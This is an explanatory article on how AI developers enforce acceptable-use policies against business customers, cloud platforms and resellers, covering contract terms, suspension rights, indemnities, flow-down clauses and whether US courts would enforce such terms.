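# Enforcing acceptable-use policies against companies and partners that deploy frontier AI models

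## Acceptable-use policies and the routes by which companies reach a model

An acceptable-use policy (or usage policy) is an AI developer's written list of the purposes for which customers may not use its model and the precautions they must take when they do use it. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, includes the list in the customer's contract or licence, which gives it legal force. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes these policies from model cards and model behaviour policies. A model card is a fact sheet that the developer publishes alongside a model. It may name uses the developer did not intend, but customers do not sign it. A model behaviour policy covers what the model itself will produce, such as which requests it refuses, rather than what people do with the model.

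Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) sell access to banks, hospitals, software firms and government departments. A deployer is a business or public body that builds a model into its own product or work. Many deployers buy access through a partner (a cloud platform, reseller or software integrator) rather than directly from the developer. Nearly all deployers accept written limits on use, but it is not clear that these limits change what they do.

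Libraries with public computers, websites, social networks and cloud hosts published acceptable-use policies long before anyone sold a language model. By April 2024, Klyman had collected such policies from 30 developers of foundation models, which are large models that other firms adapt to many tasks. Klyman coded each policy line by line and counted 127 distinct restrictions across the 30. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the most, at 69. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. The counts partly reflect drafting style. All 30 developers banned illegal use in general terms, so a policy with few restrictions can forbid much of what a longer one lists explicitly.

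The short lists leave out some uses that are lawful but dangerous. Only 7 of the 30 developers named weapons. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. All five banned illegal activity, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had a rule against developing weapons. A licensed arms maker can legally design a missile, so a ban on illegal use alone would not prevent it from using a model to do so.

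### What the rules cover

Acceptable-use policies consist mostly of banned uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, forbids all customers from designing weapons, breaking into computer networks without permission, running predictive policing or generating sexually explicit content, among other things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also ban weapons work, real-money gambling and political campaigning.

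Other rules allow a use only under certain conditions. Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A customer may use Claude to make a recommendation about a particular person in these areas only if a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation reviews it first, and the affected person is told that AI was involved. For example, a company may have Claude rank job applicants if a qualified person checks the ranking before the company acts on it and the company tells the applicants. Where the law permits, Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. OpenAI similarly forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These rules are hard to enforce because a request to rank forty CVs looks the same whether or not the company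 follows them, and what the company does with the ranking afterwards doesn't pass through the model.

The remaining rules limit who may access the model and who may pass it on. Anthropic bars customers from providing Claude in regions it does not support, from reselling it through unauthorised channels, and from training other models on its outputs without permission. The training restriction protects the developer's business at least as much as it protects the public. In Klyman's survey, 6 developers banned training other models on outputs, and another 16 banned using the model to build a competing service.

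Until October 2022, companies building on OpenAI's models had to wait for approval of each application. According to OpenAI's policy changelog, the company ended that requirement in October, stopped requiring companies to register applications in November, and from then on relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. The current policies require prior approval again, but only for national security, intelligence or law enforcement uses and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

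The published policy may not be the one that governs a given customer. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions for certain government customers. It also runs verification programmes that give vetted customers access with looser safeguards for a declared purpose, such as security testing. OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions. In an earlier post with the same title as the survey, Klyman noted that, as a result, the developer and its client know what their contract allows, while regulators and the public may assume that the public policy applies.

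### The deployment routes

A deployment route is the path by which a customer reaches the model. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations in the supply chain, and warn that such documents omit private deals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reduces the chain to developer, deployer and user, though one chain can include several deployers, in sequence or in parallel.

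The most direct route is the developer's own application programming interface (API). A travel agency that wants a booking assistant, for example, can open an account with Anthropic, get a key that lets its software send requests to Claude, and build the assistant itself. The contract is between the agency and Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the usage policy part of it. The agency may let its own customers use Claude. Anthropic counts those customers as users under its policy, though they have probably never agreed to anything with Anthropic.

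A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon Web Services (AWS) may prefer to use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own models there, and a customer that uses them agrees to Anthropic's terms. AWS runs the models and collects the fees. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic cannot see the bank's prompts and outputs on Bedrock, except for models that it designates as "Covered Models". The bank must also follow AWS's own policies.

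Different models on the same platform can have different sellers. On Bedrock, AWS sells the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, subject to Alibaba's licence terms. On Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, Microsoft sells xAI's Grok models under its own customer agreement, but gives xAI the right to enforce xAI's acceptable-use policy against the customer. Anthropic both sells and operates Claude on Foundry, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported, and InfoQ (2026) noted that this holds whether the computers belong to Microsoft or to Anthropic. If two banks built near-identical Claude assistants, one on Bedrock and one on Foundry, both would sign with Anthropic, but Anthropic would process only the Foundry bank's prompts.

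Platforms also have difficulty enforcing policies on the developers' behalf. In 2024 AWS carried models from seven developers. By Klyman's measure, Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories, where a match meant that both policies banned a use or neither did. A platform would need a separate enforcement system for each policy, and Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built any.

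Buying a model through a reseller adds another company to the arrangement but changes little else. A government department can order Claude through Carahsoft, a reseller to public bodies. The order is between the department and Carahsoft, but Anthropic's terms for these orders still require the department to follow the usage policy.

On the partner-product route, the deployer may never deal with the developer. For example, a law firm might subscribe to a research tool from a legal software company that has adapted an OpenAI model using its own legal data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses two real companies of this kind as its example. The law firm signs with the software company, which signs with OpenAI, and the law firm normally has no contract with OpenAI. Under xAI's licence for products that bundle its models, xAI has no direct contract with the product's end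 users, and the company bundling the model is responsible to xAI for each of them. The licence also provides for end users who build further products on top, so there can be another layer of users with whom xAI has no contract.

Finally, a company can run its own copy. A manufacturer might download the weights of Meta's Llama, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it inside its own network. It accepts Meta's licence, acceptable-use policy included, and after that it needs nothing more from Meta, which cannot switch the copy off. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey, 12 had released the weights of their main model in this way; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the 18 that had not. (OpenAI also lets customers install some of its software on their own systems. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), though, they may use it only with OpenAI's services and must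 delete it when the contract ends.)

### Why a business is a different kind of customer

Individuals generally can't negotiate the terms on which they use a chatbot. Pandit (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six generative AI services and found a significant imbalance of power at the consumer's expense. A business customer, however, can have more power than the developer.

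Businesses can negotiate their terms with Anthropic. Its standard commercial terms let it change the rules on 30 days' notice, but its *K12 Addendum* protects schools from material changes during their current order term. If Anthropic tightened its usage policy in a way that altered a school's obligations, the school could follow the old rules until its order ended.

A business account may also serve thousands of people. OpenAI holds the customer responsible for everything its end users do under the account, which is simple in principle. But while banning an individual hurts the person who broke the rule, suspending a hospital because one employee broke it also hurts the other staff and probably some patients. Customers know that a developer that takes this harm seriously will hesitate to suspend them.

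Anthropic treats a commercial customer's prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. Some customers also arrange zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Microsoft advertises this option for Claude on Foundry. Law firms and drug companies have good reasons to want it, but it removes the records that anyone investigating a policy breach would want to read.

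Companies' bargaining power is harder to determine. One large customer can be worth more than thousands of subscribers and can often switch providers. Klyman suggests that some developers adopt no use policy because cautious corporate lawyers might otherwise steer clients towards an unrestricted model. But Klyman also expects policies to restrain companies more than they restrain individuals, because companies worry about legal risk. Both points are informed guesses, since Klyman studied the text of the policies and had no data on what companies did with the models.

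### Four steps between a rule and its effect

A deployer that wants to ignore a rule can do so unless four things happen. For example, a recruitment firm might use a frontier model to reject job applicants without human review.

1. The rule binds the deployer. If the firm signed with the developer, it probably does. If the firm bought a hiring tool from a software vendor, the answer depends on what the vendor wrote into its own contract.
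2. Somebody notices the breach. The developer might see a stream of CVs and scores, with no sign of whether a person checked them.
3. Somebody decides that it is a breach. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" such recommendations, and a manager who approved 300 rejections in ten minutes may insist on having done exactly that.
4. A consequence follows that matters to the deployer. A warning email may not. Losing the model matters a great deal if the firm has built its whole product on it, and very little if a competitor's model can take over by Monday.

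A breach leads to a consequence that matters only if all four steps succeed. If, for illustration, each step succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, that happens about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If one step almost never succeeds, improving the other three achieves almost nothing. For example, a well-drafted contract won't stop a determined customer whose use nobody can see. Careful companies may well obey anyway, because their lawyers read the contract. That effect needs only the first step, and it is hard to measure because it produces no cases.

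The next sections cover the steps in order, starting with what the contracts require of a deployer and whether a court would enforce those requirements.

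## What the contracts say and how the rules pass down the chain

Anthropic's usage policy covers everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, so it covers a nurse who types a question into a hospital app running on Claude. Whether the policy affects what she does depends on the chain of contracts linking her to Anthropic, and on which of the policy's rules each company in between chose to pass on.

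### Anthropic's policy since November 2026

Anthropic divides the policy into three tiers: universal bans, requirements for high-risk uses, and additional guidelines for a few kinds of product. For example, under the guidelines, a company that runs a public chatbot must tell people they are talking to an AI, and a company that deploys an AI agent is responsible for whatever the agent does through its tools and browser. Anthropic says its rules target uses rather than industries, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll but not to design a missile.

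The high-risk tier now contains detailed rules for medical uses. They apply when a customer uses Claude to diagnose a condition, interpret someone's test results, or recommend or adjust a treatment, including a dose. The qualified person who reviews the recommendation must have the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation afterwards. The customer needn't name Claude when telling the patient that AI was involved.

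If Claude controls equipment directly, such as a pump that adjusts a patient's drug dose without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time. The pump must stop or stay in a safe state if the connection drops, and its dose limits must not depend on the model's output.

The high-risk rules have broad exclusions. They don't apply to general medical information, explanations of a diagnosis that a clinician has already given, or internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. A software company could say that its product only prepares analysis for a doctor, who makes the recommendation. If the doctor reads the analysis critically, the patient loses little except the disclosure. If the doctor copies it into the notes unread, the company's description is wrong, but Anthropic would need to know what happened in the consulting room to establish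 that.

The June 2024 version of Anthropic's usage policy had seven high-risk categories, and the current version has eleven. The earlier list included automated journalism, since removed, and had no rules for physical equipment. Some bans have become narrower. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited campaigning for a candidate and lobbying officials, but it now targets deception in politics, such as fake accounts and fabricated statements attributed to candidates.

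Anthropic also lowered the threshold for sanctions. In 2024 it reserved the right to act "if we learn that you have violated" the policy, and now it can act "if we suspect that you may have violated" it. According to ConductAtlas, the November revision added warnings and limits on access to a list of sanctions that already included throttling, suspension and termination. The lower threshold is more realistic, since a stream of prompts may give a developer reason to suspect a violation without confirming it.

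This change probably matters less for businesses than it appears to, because they also sign Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which let Anthropic suspend a business when Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that the business or one of its users is breaking the rules. A business suspended on suspicion alone could argue that a suspicion isn't a reasonable belief.

The 2024 version had no general rule against unauthorised resale. The current text bans it and names services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is sending them. The ban protects revenue and also helps enforcement, because a company that buys Claude from an unauthorised proxy has no contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic may not know about it.

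The provision for tailored government contracts has not changed since 2024. Under it, Anthropic alone decides whether the tailored limits and the safeguards around them are adequate, which assumes that the government will accept Anthropic's judgment.

### Suspension, notice and time to fix a breach

The large providers' business terms are similar and differ mostly in how quickly a provider can act and what the customer loses. One thing a customer can lose is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all promise business customers some protection against intellectual-property claims. If a novelist sues a customer because a model's output copied her book, the provider defends the case and pays.

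| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for suspension | Reasonable belief that the customer or its users are breaking the rules | A violation of the agreement or policies | Failure to address abuse, or severe or repeated abuse |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts, with no promise that notice comes first | Reasonable efforts to notify first, but OpenAI may skip this where necessary | Staff may contact the customer for clarification |
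| Time to fix a breach | None before suspension; 30 days before termination | None before suspension; 30 days before termination | 24 hours before suspension, in the Maps Platform terms |
| Duty to answer questions | Yes, if the request is reasonable | None among the listed customer obligations | No express duty, but ignoring a problem risks suspension |
| Loss of copyright cover | The claim arises from the customer's breach | The customer or its users disabled or ignored safety features | The customer did not follow responsible AI practices |

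The OpenAI column describes OpenAI's *Services Agreement* as of May 2025 and its November 2026 service terms. An updated agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas's summary of it still lists a policy violation as a ground for suspension.

Anthropic and OpenAI must wait 30 days to end a contract over a serious breach, but they can suspend access without that wait, which has much the same effect on a customer's app. Anthropic promises to restore access as soon as reasonably possible after the customer fixes the problem, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses in the meantime. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without alleging a breach, so on paper it almost never needs to prove a violation to drop a customer.

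OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the contract that the *Services Agreement* replaced, let OpenAI suspend a customer for "repeated or material violations" of its policies, but said OpenAI would make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. By May 2025, a single violation was enough, and OpenAI no longer made that commitment. Instead of suspending the customer, OpenAI can still ask it to suspend an individual end user's account, and can suspend that account itself if the customer doesn't do so promptly.

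Google's Maps Platform terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, give customers 24 hours to correct a violation after Google notifies them of it. Google may skip this in some cases, including when it reasonably believes that suspension is needed to protect its services or other customers.

Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use Claude. This duty is unusual, and it could be important because asking the customer is the easiest way to find out what people do after the model has answered. But a customer can respond with assurances and no evidence, so the duty is weaker than an audit right, which lets the developer inspect the records itself.

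The terms that OpenAI offers US federal agencies, which the government's procurement agency approved on 30 April 2026, are quite different. They no longer list a policy violation as a ground for suspending the service. OpenAI can still suspend an agency if the law requires it or in a "Security Emergency", which the terms define broadly enough to include a credible risk of harm, or of liability for OpenAI. The agency does not indemnify OpenAI. An agency is generally subject to the usage policies in effect when it last signed or renewed, so one that signed in May 2026 would not be subject to the policies OpenAI adopted in November.

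Cloud platforms add their own rules to the developer's. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) says that its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct has, since June, also covered Foundry models that Microsoft doesn't sell itself. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, explains that the code had previously covered only Microsoft's own AI services and the models it sold directly, and that a violation could lead to suspension. A company using Claude on Foundry must therefore follow both Anthropic's rules and Microsoft's, and Microsoft could cut it off over conduct that Anthropic accepts. A Claude customer on Amazon Bedrock is in the same position with AWS.

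### Passing the rules to the next customer

A flow-down clause obliges a customer to impose the same limits on its own customers. OpenAI uses a narrow one for its Prompt-to-Voice feature, which creates synthetic voices from text descriptions. A business that uses the feature must require its end users to get consent before reproducing anyone's voice and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

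Usage policies mostly pass down the chain differently. OpenAI's customers promise that they will not break the policies and "will not permit End Users to" do so. Google Cloud (2026) had customers agree not to allow third parties or end users to misuse its services. Anthropic's Commercial Terms allow the customer and its users to use Claude only in compliance with the policy. All three make the customer responsible for what its users do but let the customer decide how to control them.

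A developer could check compliance with a true flow-down clause by reading the customer's standard contract, but a promise not to permit misuse is hard to test until somebody has misused the product. Even then, the customer can say that it didn't permit the misuse.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms require customers to notify their users in writing that factual statements in Claude's outputs need independent checking. The same part of the terms doesn't require customers to tell users about the human-review rule, but a careful customer will do so anyway, because it is responsible if users ignore the rule.

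A customer that buys the model itself from a reseller usually has a contract with the developer, unlike one that buys a product with the model inside. This leaves the developer in a stronger position. Google Cloud applies its terms of service directly to most customers of its unaffiliated resellers, and under its agreement for public bodies that buy through a reseller, Google itself provides the service. Anthropic likewise contracts directly with the US agencies that order through Carahsoft. The reseller still has a role in enforcement. Google Cloud tells resellers that they define the customer's terms of use and must explain any suspension, and the customer has to work with the reseller to get it lifted.

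A provider's policy can also change during a customer's contract. Anthropic revised its policy in June 2024, again with effect from September 2025 (*Usage policy update*, 2025), and again in November 2026. If a software company signed a three-year contract with a hospital in early 2024, the contract would span all three revisions. Unless it lets the company update its terms, the hospital's obligations would still be those of early 2024, while the company's obligations to Anthropic would have changed.

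Customers may also miss changes to the rules. In January 2026 Microsoft added detailed terms for models from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs to its Product Terms, where its monthly change log would record any revision. In June it moved them to a documentation page. As SAMexpert points out, Microsoft can now change the terms between updates without formal notice.

### One chain, from Anthropic to a clinician

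Suppose a medical software firm builds a tool that reads blood results and suggests doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. The tool runs on Claude through Microsoft Foundry, and 40 hospitals use it. At one of them, a doctor approves the suggested doses.

Anthropic promises to provide Claude to the software firm and to defend the firm against certain intellectual-property claims. In return, the firm promises to keep itself and its users within the usage policy, answer reasonable questions about its use, and defend Anthropic if a third party sues over use that breaks the policy. Because a warfarin dose is a medical recommendation, the firm's promise includes qualified review of each dose and disclosure to each patient. The firm can't do either itself, because both happen inside the hospital.

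Microsoft supplies the platform. The firm promises Microsoft that it will follow the Code of Conduct, and Microsoft can suspend the firm if it doesn't. The firm owes duties to Microsoft and Anthropic separately, whatever the two companies have promised each other.

The contract between the hospital and the software firm matters most, and Anthropic doesn't write it. A careful firm would have the hospital promise that a qualified clinician will review every dose before anyone acts on it, that patients will be told about the AI, and that the firm can suspend the hospital if either stops happening. A less careful firm might write only that the tool supports clinical judgment and that the hospital is responsible for its use. That wording protects the firm reasonably well against the hospital, but it doesn't require the hospital to tell patients about the AI, even though the firm has promised Anthropic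 that they will be told.

The clinician's obligations come from her employment contract, the hospital's procedures and professional regulation. If the hospital's procedure is to check each dose against the patient's record, she has promised to do that. She has made no promise to the software firm beyond perhaps clicking through its terms, and none to Anthropic. The patient has promised nothing and depends entirely on the others. He should be told that AI was involved, but if nobody tells him, he won't know there is anything to complain about.

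If the clinician starts approving 60 doses in ten minutes without reading them, she breaks the hospital's procedure. The hospital breaks its contract with the software firm if that contract requires review, and otherwise may not have broken anything. The software firm breaks Anthropic's terms in either case, because its users are using Claude outside the policy.

Anthropic's main sanction is to suspend the software firm, which would take the tool away from all 40 hospitals, including the 39 where doctors read the results. Only the hospital can discipline the clinician, and only the software firm can cut off that one hospital. The most useful thing Anthropic can do is probably to use its right to ask questions and press the firm to cut that hospital off, though it first has to learn of the problem.

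The firm would face somewhat different rules with an OpenAI model. OpenAI states in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and makes the customer responsible for complying with the law in any medical use. That reads more like a disclaimer than a ban. The rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations, are more concrete. Users must verify its output, must not rely primarily or solely on it for decisions about a patient, and must not use it to analyse medical images or heart traces. OpenAI's power to target individual accounts wouldn't help much with the warfarin tool, because the clinician would normally have an account with the software firm, not OpenAI.

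### Why losing an indemnity can matter more than the policy

If the software firm breaks Anthropic's terms, the Commercial Terms limit the damages it owes Anthropic directly. They exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the firm pays $500,000 a year, Anthropic could recover at most $500,000 for an ordinary breach. The cap does not apply to indemnities.

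Suppose the publisher of a drug guide sues the firm because its tool reproduced long passages from the guide, and a court awards $8 million. If Anthropic's indemnity applies, Anthropic runs the defence and pays the award. Otherwise the firm pays its own lawyers and the award, which is 16 times its annual bill for Claude. The indemnity doesn't cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's breach of the agreement. So if the firm's engineers had extracted the text by bypassing Claude's safeguards, which the usage policy forbids, the firm would probably have to pay.

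For a large company, the risk of losing the indemnity can be a stronger reason to comply than the threat of suspension. To suspend a customer, the developer must notice a breach and then act against a company that may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year to it. In a lawsuit, lawyers on every side will examine how the customer used the model, and a developer facing an $8 million bill has an interest in finding a breach. A company that loses access can also move to another supplier, perhaps within days, but the new supplier's indemnity won't cover outputs from the old model. The indemnity is worth less to a start-up with little money, because it is a less attractive target for copyright suits and has fewer assets to lose, and a judgment of that size would probably bankrupt it anyway.

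This argument rests on the wording of contracts and on incentives, not on cases. It also works only for some rules. A copyright claim over the drug guide has nothing to do with whether a doctor checked the warfarin doses, so skipping the checks would probably not cost the firm its cover. (Anthropic could argue otherwise, because it promises to defend only use "in accordance with these Terms", and use without the required review arguably falls outside that altogether.)

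Most conditions on providers' indemnities concern safety features. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters, citation features or safety restrictions. Its older business terms excluded claims arising from any failure to comply with the agreement or the law. The newer condition is narrower but easier to check, since a company can usually establish whether a filter was on.

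Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment similarly depends on the customer using the required guardrails and content filters. A customer that connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, loses cover for that model's outputs unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required protections. Google Cloud promises cover on the assumption that the customer follows responsible AI practices, and the foundation models it lists as covered through its Vertex AI service are all Google's own, such as Gemini and Imagen. These terms give companies a good reason to leave the filters on and stay with the provider's own models, but much less reason to have a qualified person review decisions.

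The customer's indemnity of the developer is more closely tied to the human-review rule. Suppose a patient bleeds after taking a wrong dose and sues Anthropic. If nobody reviewed the dose, the claim relates to use that violates the usage policy, and the software firm must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, with no cap. Having doctors review doses would remove that ground, but the firm might still have to indemnify Anthropic, because the indemnity also covers claims related to its users' inputs, and the patient's blood results were an input.

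OpenAI's version is broader still. The customer indemnifies OpenAI for claims related to the customer's application, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A firm that builds on OpenAI's models would therefore owe the same indemnity after a wrong dose if every doctor had followed the policy perfectly, so this clause gives it no extra reason to make them follow it. (The firm still has other reasons, including avoiding the lawsuit in the first place.)

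These protections also stop at the developer's direct customer. Anthropic promises to defend the software firm and its personnel, but not the 40 hospitals. If the publisher of the drug guide sued one of the hospitals instead, the hospital would have only the protection it had negotiated with the software firm. Unless the firm offers its own indemnity on the same conditions, the hospital would not lose any protection by ignoring those conditions.

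## Whether a court would enforce the terms

A developer can cut off a customer that breaks the rules without going to court, as long as the model runs on machines that the developer or a cooperative platform controls. It needs a court if it wants compensation or wants to stop a company it can't cut off, such as one running a downloaded copy. The possibility of a lawsuit might also discourage customers from breaking the rules, but probably only if their lawyers think the developer could win.

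Henderson and Lemley (2025), a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, doubt that a developer would win most cases over its terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, they find serious problems with nearly all the claims a developer could bring under US law. Their doubts are strongest about downloaded models and bans on competition. They think some specific safety rules could hold up against a customer that actually agreed to them.

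### Copyright in weights and outputs

Software companies often enforce licence restrictions through copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can sue a company that copies it in breach of the licence's conditions. This works only for conditions tied to the copyright itself, and breaking any other promise in the licence is a matter for contract law. An AI developer could use copyright this way only if it held a copyright in the model or in what the model produces.

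A developer almost certainly has no copyright in its model's outputs. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and in 2023 it compared prompting a model to instructing a commissioned artist. A user can ask for a poem about copyright law, but the machine chooses the words. A user who reworks the result heavily may own something, but the developer won't. Developers also assign any rights they might have in outputs to their users. Anthropic's consumer terms make this assignment conditional on the user following the rules, but the condition has little effect if Anthropic has no rights to assign.

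Copyright in the weights is harder to establish. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley think the weights therefore probably have no human author. They add that weights are a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright doesn't cover procedures. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't readily read it. A developer could cite this in reply, but object code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, and the weights have no such human-written original.

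A developer might instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. But it usually doesn't own that data, and gathering everything on the public internet involves little creative selection. It would also be arguing that its model contains the works it was trained on, as authors and publishers suing AI companies allege. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but users can replace it with other software that does the same job.

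### When copyright law overrides a contract

Without a copyright, the developer has to rely mainly on contract, which requires that the customer agreed to the terms. US courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, and a federal appeals court said in 2025 that terms merely posted on a website don't bind visitors. Most large developers meet this minimal requirement.

Preemption is a bigger obstacle. Contract law in the US is state law, and federal copyright law displaces, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The argument is that because Congress left facts, ideas and some other material free for anyone to copy, a company shouldn't be able to use its terms of service to stop people from copying it.

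Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright. Under that reasoning, nearly any usage policy would survive. The Second Circuit, in New York, took a stricter view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court decided that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

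A second form of preemption applies when a state-law claim would frustrate the purposes of the federal statute. Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, relied on it in 2024 when the social network X sued Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. X held only a licence to its users' posts, and he found that the company was using its terms to set up a private copyright system.

A ban on using a model's outputs to train competing models closely resembles the claim that Genius lost, because the developer is trying to control the reuse of text it doesn't own. Henderson and Lemley consider these bans the least likely to survive in court, and competition law may provide further grounds for striking them down. They think safety rules are more likely to be enforced. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malware protects the public, so a court could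 see both as rules about conduct rather than copying.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's human-review rule ought to be fairly safe. Requiring a qualified person to check a rejection before a job applicant receives it has almost nothing to do with copying. The rule is more likely to be weak in its wording, since the parties could argue at length about what counts as a review.

### Why a negotiated contract is stronger

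Judge Alsup noted that the X case did not involve "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". X had imposed its terms on hundreds of millions of people who had no say in them. By contrast, a hospital group whose lawyers spent two months negotiating with a developer could hardly claim that it didn't notice the terms. The hospital group's promise to pay also helps the developer, because courts are less likely to find that copyright law displaces a contract that includes such a promise.

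Many business customers don't negotiate, however. A ten-person start-up that opens an API account normally accepts the standard terms with a click. Because it has agreed to the terms and pays, the developer's case would be stronger than X's but weaker than the case against the hospital group.

The dispute between Fastcase and Alexi gives some idea of what a fight over a business licence looks like. Fastcase had licensed its legal data to Alexi, which built a generative AI product. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase thought the licence didn't allow this use, and Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to rule it out. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, among other things. On 10 December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the relationship while the case continued.

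A model developer could easily end up in Fastcase's position. A business that has built its product on a supplier's licence has strong reasons to dispute what a clause means and to ask a court to restore its access if the supplier cuts it off.

### What a developer could recover

Suppose a recruitment firm pays Anthropic $200,000 a year and uses Claude to reject 5,000 job applicants with no human review. Anthropic sues and proves the breach. Contract damages compensate the claimant for its own losses, and Anthropic has hardly any, because the firm paid for every request. The harm fell on the rejected applicants, who aren't part of the case. Anthropic could claim damage to its reputation, but it would have trouble quantifying that, and the cap in its commercial terms would limit ordinary damages to $200,000 here.

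Henderson and Lemley see a similar problem when a user passes a model's outputs to a third party. Even if that breaks the contract, the developer would struggle to show what it lost.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, may be more useful than damages. US courts generally grant one only where money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, so the difficulty of pricing the harm would help the developer. But an order telling the recruitment firm to stop using Claude adds little, because Anthropic can switch off the firm's account the same day.

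### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. For years companies used it against people who had only broken a website's terms, on the theory that they had exceeded their authorised access. The Supreme Court ended most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people don't exceed their access simply by using it for a forbidden purpose. The recruitment firm has a valid account, so skipping the human review isn't hacking. Henderson and Lemley think talking a model out of its refusals isn't hacking either.

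They are also sceptical of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's safety guardrails is not circumvention under the statute.

The developer has a stronger claim against someone who gets past a login. Henderson and Lemley describe such claims as better tested and more likely to succeed, so suspending an account probably has a legal effect as well as a practical one. A customer that ignores the rules before being suspended has at most broken a contract, but one that returns after suspension with somebody else's key may be breaking a federal statute.

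### Downloaded weights

The developer's position is weaker in nearly every respect once a company has its own copy of the model, because there is no account to close and no login to protect. An open-weight licence normally depends on copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses that permission. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission to copy them.

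The developer may still have a contract with whoever downloaded the model from the official source. Meta, for example, requires people to click through an agreement before downloading Llama. But others often upload the same weights elsewhere with the licence altered or missing, and a manufacturer that gets its copy this way has not agreed to the developer's terms.

In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its first Llama model. Some recipients contested them, copies kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot for military use on an early version of Llama. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, and Meta said this one was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back.

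Public authorities can also sue under other laws. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit rests on state law against unfair business practices, so it doesn't depend on whether any model licence is enforceable.

### Breaches further down the chain

Contracts generally bind only the people who made them, a rule lawyers call privity. Suppose Anthropic sells Claude to a software vendor, which builds a hiring tool and sells it to a recruitment agency. The vendor's contract requires the agency to have a person review every rejection. The agency lets the tool reject 5,000 people without that review.

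The agency has broken its promise to the vendor, but it never promised Anthropic anything, so Anthropic can't sue it for breach of contract. The vendor can sue the agency, and Anthropic can sue the vendor because the vendor's users are violating the policy. Neither suit is attractive, because the vendor would be suing its own customer over harm to third parties, and Anthropic would be suing a customer that had put the right clause in its contract with the agency. If the vendor had left the clause out, nobody would have a contract claim against the agency over the missing reviews, although the applicants might have claims under employment law.

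The vendor could name Anthropic in its contract as a party entitled to enforce the clause. Microsoft's terms for Grok on Foundry already give xAI a similar right.

A developer could also try suing the outsider for interfering with the developer's contract with another party. Henderson and Lemley report that courts have rejected such claims in similar disputes over scraping.

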